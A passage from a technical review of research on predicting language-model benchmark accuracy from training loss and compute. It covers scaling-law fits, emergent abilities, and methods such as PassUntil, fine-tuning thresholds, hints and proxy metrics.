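- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** scores improve but scatter widely.
- **Trendless:** scores show no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stay flat and then rise steeply.

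Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable, so it isn't safe to assume that a new benchmark will be. Lourie, Hu and Cho consider sigmoids hard to extrapolate, so they would classify a task whose scores followed one perfectly as a breakthrough rather than as predictable. The 39% therefore measures how often one simple family of curves works, and the other 61% of tasks may still have a stable relation to the loss.

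Many of the tasks were also very hard for the models. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and most were much smaller, so a task may show no trend because all of them scored near chance. The share of predictable tasks could well be higher among those on which small models clearly beat chance, but those tasks can be irregular too. Gadre and colleagues accurately predicted the average over 17 tasks, yet scores on one of them, CommonsenseQA, were nonmonotonic.

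Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, and found that the result depended on which text they used to measure validation loss. With C4 text, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. With code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better, reaching higher scores even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

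Both plots had the same models and benchmark scores, and only the horizontal positions changed. RedPajama includes program code and C4 contains very little, so a C4 model has a higher loss on code than its general ability would suggest. A C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code is probably the better model of English.

This reversal may not be a problem for a developer who keeps the training data fixed, because every model moves in a similar way. It matters for anyone who uses the curves to choose between datasets or fits one curve to open models from many developers.

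*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a scaling law fitted to the loss on held-out training documents, which the team used to choose a batch size, the amount of text per training step. Halving that batch size in a run of 2 trillion tokens should not have helped, but it raised the mean benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%. A gain that small could be noise, but the team took it as a sign that the predicted batch size or learning rate was wrong. To find out whether the error came from the formula or the validation text, they checked whether loss and benchmarks ranked models in the same order. The agreement score was 42% with held-out training documents, 87% with selected web documents and 93% with benchmark text. It was 94% with code, but the team had picked those code datasets because they agreed with programming benchmarks, so the selection partly accounts for that figure.

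**Two laboratories, different trends.** Gadre and colleagues and a second group, Magnusson and colleagues (2025), had both tested models on ten of the same tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho put the two sets of results on the same axis by measuring the loss on C4 for 200 of the second group's checkpoints, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Three of the ten tasks behaved differently:

- MMLU scores rose in both sets, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed greatly.
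- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in the other set. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options.
- BoolQ looked trendless in Magnusson and colleagues' results, because their models covered too narrow a range of losses. Gadre and colleagues' wider range made the trend visible.

The BoolQ result comes from a lack of data, which testing more varied models would fix. The change in CommonsenseQA is worse for forecasters, because whether a forecast is possible may depend on test details that most readers would ignore. Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend that researchers plot their own data and check the fit before relying on a law from someone else's experiment.

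They limit their conclusion to current practice and expect better methods could make the laws more reliable. Researchers have since made some progress on the first step. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws exist even for models with a few million parameters, although extrapolating them still requires care.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

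Krajewski and colleagues, a group at Apple, replied in December 2025 that benchmark accuracy is more predictable than its reputation suggests, and that the detour through the loss is part of the problem. Their direct forecast uses a power law for the logarithm of accuracy:

−ln Q = A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Q is the accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1.

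This form, Q = exp(−A·C^(−α)), is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. A score of 1% would rise to 10%, then to 32%, 56% and 75% with each further factor of ten. The curve is steepest at Q = 37%, so it rises from 0% faster than it approaches 100%. It also matches the exact-match rule from the metric explanation if the total loss on the correct answer falls towards zero as a power law.

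Krajewski and colleagues tested the law on 12 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. They fixed the number of training tokens at 20 per parameter and mixed code and mathematics into the training data, which helped small models make progress on those subjects. They fitted the law's constants to runs with up to 6·10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

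The power law's average error was 2.0 points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a science test (0.5 points), and largest on GSM8K (5.6 points). A broken scaling law had a larger average error, 2.5 points, but did better than the power law on six of the 12 benchmarks. A variant of the power law with separate terms for model size and data also worked for other ratios of tokens to parameters, with an average error of 1.8 points.

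Krajewski and colleagues also used the same runs to make two-step forecasts, which predict task loss first and then convert it to accuracy. The direct power law was off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.7 for two-step forecasts using a sigmoid and 4.4 for those using a straight line. They attribute the difference to the second step magnifying errors in the predicted loss. This is plausible wherever the sigmoid is steep, and the ladder results show it happening on ARC Challenge.

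But compounding may not be the whole explanation. Krajewski and colleagues write that two-step methods often fit the training runs better but extrapolate worse, and on ARC Challenge their sigmoid did fit those runs better than the broken law. Averaged over all benchmarks, however, the typical error on the runs used for fitting was 1.7 points for the two-step sigmoid and 1.1 for the direct power law, so some of the two-step method's disadvantage existed before any extrapolation.

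Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, the average error was over 30 points for both targets, compared with about four for the two-step method. So removing a step does not guarantee a better forecast. The Apple law has only two constants per benchmark, which limits how far off its extrapolations can be, and its targets were much closer to the fitted runs.

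In principle, a two-step forecast has no more information about the target than a direct one, because both start from the target's compute, or its size and data. Predicting loss first helps only if it makes the curve easier to fit. It lets researchers use the loss and accuracy of every checkpoint, whereas Krajewski and colleagues' curve gets one point from each finished run. Once the large run has started, the developer can also replace the predicted loss with a measured one.

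Krajewski and colleagues fitted sigmoids from several measures to accuracy, including the validation loss, the log-probability of the right answer and the Brier score. All of them fitted the data well, with R² above 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the two-step forecasts still missed by more than four points on average, even over a short distance.

For the direct fit, Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They add that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Excluding low scores is sensible for forecasting, but it removes the part of the curve that the dispute over emergence is about.

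On a four-option benchmark with α = 0.3, a model that scores 30% just passes the cut-off. Under the law, a model with a tenth of the compute would score 25.3% and be excluded. If the ability instead appeared at a sharp threshold, the smaller model might score exactly 25%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points, which is too large to tell these two scores apart. The good forecasts above the cut-off are therefore compatible with either a gradual or a sudden start to the rise.

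Other forecasters have narrowed their data in similar ways. Gadre and colleagues selected tasks on which small models beat chance, and Bhagia and colleagues chose an answer format in which they did. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (2025) describes a two-step forecast through pretraining loss. According to Krajewski and colleagues, its second step covers only models in which the ability has already emerged. The published successes therefore support only the claim that forecasters can predict how accuracy continues to rise once it has begun rising.

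### Forecasting from token-level losses and earlier scores

Hu, Pan and colleagues proposed NeuNeu, a neural network, in place of fixed formulas. It forecasts the rest of a training run from token-level losses and the scores in the first fifth of the run.

Hu, Pan and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public pretraining runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. Each run had 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 accuracy curves. They randomly deleted some of the scores during training so that NeuNeu learned to handle missing ones.

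Over all 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a sigmoid that predicts accuracy from average loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues also held 13 tasks out of the training data, and NeuNeu predicted accuracy on these better than sigmoids fitted directly to them. NeuNeu gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the actual scores contained 77.6% of them.

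Developers may care more about whether a forecast can be used to pick the better of two runs. NeuNeu's forecasts were right in 76.6% of comparisons and the sigmoid's in 63.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

NeuNeu kept about 90% of its improvement over the sigmoid when it was given only the earlier scores, and the token-level losses added the rest. Adding the average loss instead of the token-level losses did not help. Ruan and colleagues also made good forecasts without loss, using scores on other benchmarks.

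NeuNeu and the sigmoid each had a slight advantage in this comparison. The sigmoid was given the true future loss. NeuNeu could use a run's early scores to correct for the effect of training data, which shifts the curve from loss to accuracy. The sigmoid couldn't correct for this because Hu, Pan and colleagues fitted one curve per task to runs on 24 different datasets.

Unlike the ladder, NeuNeu needs data from the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. It was trained on models with at most 1 billion parameters and worked on models with up to 12 billion, but each prediction also used the early results of that model's own run. If a score is still at chance after the first fifth, the earlier scores are little help in predicting when it will rise.

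### Why averages are easier to predict

The contrast in Gadre and colleagues' results, with tiny misses on the average and large ones on single tasks, has a simple statistical explanation. Suppose that the forecasts for n tasks each have a typical error of σ, and that the errors of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average is then

σ·√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)·ρ)

With 17 tasks and a typical error of 8 points each, the average is typically off by 1.9 points if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.25, it is off by 4.3 points, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 4. Averaging reduces errors specific to one task, such as those caused by a small test set or an odd answer format, but not errors that the tasks share. For example, if a forecaster overestimates the large model's loss, the predictions for most tasks will be too low.

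Averaging also smooths the curve. If 17 tasks each rise steeply at a different loss, their average climbs in small steps that an exponential can fit closely. Neither a jump on one task nor a fall on another, such as CommonsenseQA, changes the average much.

A developer may need only the average accuracy to compare two datasets or decide how large a model to train. But the average is of little use for predicting one particular ability, because even if a forecast of 60% for the average is correct, the model could score 20% or 95% on any single task. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave forecasts for single tasks to future work.

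*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2026) groups tasks whose difficulty changes with scale in similar ways and uses the groups to build a more stable basis for prediction. If accuracy on the tasks in a group rises together, averaging over them reduces noise without blurring the rise. But a forecaster can group tasks only by behaviour that the small models already show, and can't distinguish between tasks on which those models all score at chance.

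## Whether a rise can be predicted before it begins

Forecasters usually avoid tasks on which their models score near chance. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, excluded near-chance runs. But tasks with near-chance scores matter most to someone who wants warning of a new ability, including a dangerous one. Ordinary scores can't provide that warning, so researchers have tried to get other information from weak models, for instance by letting them try a task thousands of times or showing them part of a solution.

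### Two curves with the same beginning

The earlier compute example used a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 2.1 nats. A second curve could have the same floor and steepness but a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 2.173 nats.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 2.1 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint 2.173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.60 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10^22 | 2.34 | 27.1% | 27.0% |
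| 10^23 | 2.15 | 48.8% | 39.5% |
| 10^24 | 2.02 | 82.8% | 47.7% |

The curves differ by about 0.1 points at 10^22 FLOP and by 35 points at 10^24. As before, a higher midpoint offsets a lower ceiling at high losses.

The standard error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.4 points, which is too large to tell from the two smallest models' scores which curve is right. The test would need about 600,000 questions for the gap at 10^22 FLOP to reach two standard errors. If both models score exactly 25%, the steepness is unknown too, and even a curve that never rises fits the data.

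van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how badly this can go with real models. They fitted a sigmoid in model size to the two smallest Qwen2.5 chat models on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. It predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

That fit used 10 attempts per problem. In a separate experiment with 4,096 attempts per problem, the two small models scored 0.18% and 0.67%. A sigmoid through those scores predicts about 20% for the large model, which is much closer to its actual score. Imprecise measurement therefore caused some of the failure.

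Predicting accuracy from loss does not solve the problem, because fitting the sigmoid still requires accuracies that have begun to rise. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this approach on Delphi, a series of open models that the Marin project trained with one recipe and up to 10^23 FLOP. They first predicted each model's loss on GSM8K solutions, then converted it into accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to the smaller models. The forecast stayed near zero and was 16 to 24 points too low for the largest model.

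### Counting rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a way to measure very small success rates. A model answers the same question repeatedly until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the score for the question is r/K. The researchers stop after a set maximum, such as 100,000 attempts.

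A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would score zero 99% of the time on an ordinary test of 100 questions this hard. PassUntil can distinguish this model from one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Unlike edit distance, PassUntil gives no partial credit, so the forecast concerns the kind of success people care about.

The scores aren't exact success rates, however. Although r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, it is too high on average when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate averages 0.7% with r = 1 and 0.2% with r = 2.

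Hu, Liu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They forecast scores with the law that Krajewski and colleagues later used, but with the number of parameters in place of compute. They fitted it to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of the largest one. They tried one curve for each test and then one for each question, using the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that the small models almost never solved.

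| Test | Actual score | One curve per test | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's best-known result is the first HumanEval forecast, which was off by 0.05% of the actual score. The worst forecast made with separate curves was off by 19%. It was for Emoji Movie, a task in which the model names a film from a row of emojis, and which researchers have often cited as an emergent ability.

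These results show that the small models already had a little of each ability and that it grew regularly. But the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest and still solved at most 6% of the problems, so none of the forecasts reached the steep part of a curve.

The law also failed on some tasks. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to learn unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster as the models grew, so a law fitted to the smallest models would have predicted too little improvement. On the other three, at least one small model never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

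Hu, Liu and colleagues suggest that this acceleration happens because a model contains several circuits that can solve the task, and a faster-improving one takes over. A curve based on two circuits fitted better, though they call their test superficial. Multiple steps within a task would slow progress instead, because if each step follows the law with its own exponent, the slowest-improving step eventually dominates. If the circuit explanation is right, even precise measurements of weak models could reflect a circuit that stronger models no longer rely on.

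PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. With four options, a model guessing at random passes after four attempts on average, which hides any small amount of knowledge.

### Opposite trends under a flat average

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) looked for changes that accuracy missed on multiple-choice tests. They sorted MMLU's questions into ten groups by how well weak models did on them, then followed each group across 56 models. Their measure was based on the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options, so it could register these changes.

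As compute increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. The average score stayed flat among weak models because these opposing trends roughly cancelled out. It rose once performance was improving on both groups of questions.

One of the hard questions asks where heat does not flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Weak models gave an average probability of 18% to the right option and 29% to the option that would be right without the "not". A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation can do worse than one that guesses at random.

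Some of the pattern could appear even if the models knew nothing, because the question groups depend on the weak models' answers. Suppose these models give the letter A 40% of the probability and each other letter 20%. Questions whose answer is A then look easy and the rest look hard. If somewhat stronger models lose this bias, the probability of the right answer falls from 40% to 25% on the "easy" questions and rises from 20% to 25% on the "hard" ones, while the average stays at 25%.

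An "easy" question in the paper fits this explanation. It asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, with options running from 90% down to 30%. Weak models assigned the options probabilities of 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, in that order. This pattern could easily come from a bias toward early letters or large numbers rather than knowledge about the 1930s.

Wu and Lo used their finding to forecast the rise. They divided the questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted separate polynomials to the easiest and hardest groups, using only models below the threshold. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. This predicted the rise better than a sigmoid did on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian.

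However, the researchers chose the threshold by hand from the full accuracy curve, which a forecaster wouldn't have before the rise. They also chose the degree of each polynomial, five for easy questions and two for hard ones, to suit the shapes they had already observed. A fifth-degree polynomial usually climbs or falls steeply just beyond the data it was fitted to, so a sharp rise in the forecast is weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

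### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models trained on a task start to improve on it at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see examples in a prompt. More training examples move the threshold further. The researchers used this shift to estimate where the threshold would be without fine-tuning:

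1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance.
2. Fine-tune each one on random samples of the task's training data, varying the size of the sample.
3. Fit a curve that relates the threshold to the number of examples.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

The fitted formula is

accuracy = A·max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of training examples, and E(D) is the loss threshold. B is the floor, A is the slope above it, and k, α and C determine how the threshold moves. The formula has a kink like the one Du and colleagues proposed for MMLU.

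Snell and colleagues fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. They compared its predictions with the actual thresholds for the OpenLLaMA series, which they estimated using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models as well. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold.

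The later checkpoints were removed to test how early the method could predict a rise. It still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first model above the threshold on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K. The margin was smaller on CoLA, at 2.3 times, and on CommonsenseQA, at 1.9 times. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's programming ability from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems.

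An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in compute. In the invented model family, reaching a loss of 2.1 takes 2.2·10^23 FLOP and reaching 2.0 takes 1.5·10^24, nearly seven times as much. Many of the errors were well below 0.1, but a forecast could be within 0.1 nats and still be wrong about which generation of models will have the ability.

The method is also designed to predict only where the rise begins, not how far or how fast scores will climb afterwards. Snell and colleagues compared several formulas for the threshold on the same four tasks, already knowing where the rise began in each, so the method might do worse on a new task.

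The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or it may bring out an ability that the model already has but can't use when it is only prompted. In the second case, the weak models' flat scores would understate what they can do.

### Supplying part of the solution

van Adrichem and colleagues left the models unchanged and made the tasks easier, using three kinds of hint:

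- **Truncation:** the prompt contains the first part of a worked solution.
- **Masking:** the prompt contains the whole solution, but with some of the words hidden.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, usually one that has seen the solution, influences the choice of each token.

They removed the final answer from the solutions used for truncation and masking, so that models couldn't simply copy it. Then they varied the amount of help, H, and fitted one formula to all the results:

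accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + exp(−(β₁S + β₂H + β₃))))

S is the logarithm of compute or model size, and F is the score of models that can't yet do the task. B and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and the β values are fitted constants. Help (H) and scale (S) appear in the same sum, so a fixed amount of help has the same effect as a fixed increase in S. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

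Hints can resolve ambiguity like that in the two-curve example, because enough help moves a small model up the steep part of the curve and towards its ceiling. But the forecast then depends on the curve having the same shape without hints. With logit mixing, the ceiling A mainly reflects the stronger model's ability, so it is poor evidence of how high the evaluated models could eventually score on their own.

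The best results came from logit mixing with the Delphi models on GSM8K. Without hints, these models scored near zero until about 10^22 FLOP. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and used it to predict the score of the 10^23 FLOP model. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low. With models up to 10^22 FLOP added, the sigmoid was still 12 points too low.

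The average error over nine forecasts fell from 10.2 points to 3.3 when the forecasts used up to three training runs at each level of compute instead of only the original run.

The researchers also tested truncation and masking on Qwen and Gemma chat models, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Across all the model families, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. Averaging the forecasts from truncation and masking beat the plain sigmoid in 17 of 19 tests. On Delphi, one method's long-distance forecasts were far too high and the other's were far too low, so some of the average's accuracy came from errors that cancelled.

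To be useful for prediction, a hint must help a model with some relevant ability more than a model with none. Giving a model the final answer with probability H, and otherwise letting it work alone, doesn't meet this condition. Its expected score is H + (1 − H)a, where a is its unaided score, so two models that both score zero unaided have the same expected score at every level of help. Extra attempts meet the condition to some extent. Forecasts that used the number of attempts as the amount of help were generally better than the plain sigmoid's but worse than those from truncation and masking.

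*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) studies base models that can't yet act as coding agents. These models score near zero on tasks such as fixing a bug in a software project, partly because they can't operate the tools. The researchers recorded successful attempts by stronger models and ran the project's tests after every change to the code. They treated the first change that made the tests pass as the decisive step.

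They then showed each base model everything before that step and measured three things: how much probability it gave to the recorded change, whether it could pick that change from four options, and whether any of several changes it wrote itself passed the tests. On ten open base models, all three measures put the models in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions' ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. With recordings from a separate benchmark, the rank correlations were 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95. The correlation with HumanEval scores was −0.39.

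Post-training differs between developers, so Yu and colleagues also post-trained three of the base models with the same recipe. These models scored 29%, 53% and 61% on SWE-bench Verified, in the order the measures had indicated. Three models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result makes it less likely that differences in post-training produced the ranking.

The study shows that models with almost identical scores near zero can differ in ways that matter later. But it ranks existing models after the same later stage of training, and doesn't predict what score a larger model will reach or how much pretraining an agent needs before it can work alone.

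In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran each model over an expert's solution, without having it generate any text, and recorded statistics for every token, such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely. Weighting the tokens in different ways gave 80 measures in all.

A combination of these measures ranked 18 models on six reasoning benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The researchers learned the combination from other benchmarks, so they didn't need scores on the one they were predicting. In a second experiment, they used models with as few as 4 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, and were right more than 85% of the time.

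They also used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The average error was 2.4 points with their measures and 5.9 with ordinary loss.

For harder reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the measures but not accuracy. The measures improved smoothly along a power law, but that trend doesn't show at what value a model starts solving problems. Finding that value would again require models that can already solve some.

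### Forecasts made before the result was known

A convincing test would start with a task on which every available model scores at chance. The forecaster would publish a prediction of when scores will rise and by how much, then wait for stronger models. None of these studies has completed such a test.

Most of these studies reconstructed known rises. The researchers kept the stronger models' scores out of the fit, but they often chose tasks on which they knew those models did well, so false alarms remain largely untested. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main results any model family in which even the largest model scored zero. A method that always predicted a rise would have an advantage in such a comparison.

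With PassUntil, Hu, Liu and colleagues came closer to predicting a rise before it begins. They say they could predict their largest model's HumanEval score before its training started, but the small models were already succeeding occasionally.

Other forecasters published predictions in advance but relied on models that had already improved. Ruan and colleagues applied their method to newer benchmarks, but chose ones on which some open models already scored well enough to give a signal. Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a forecast for the Delphi project, registered in advance, that predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.2% using 300 times less compute. The project also forecast MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores, but it used other developers' models to learn how loss translates into accuracy. This can work for a developer who is catching up, but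 developers at the frontier have no stronger models to learn from.

The best example of predicting a rise before it begins is a forecast by Snell and colleagues. They chose APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning these models, they predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, so they could not check the prediction.
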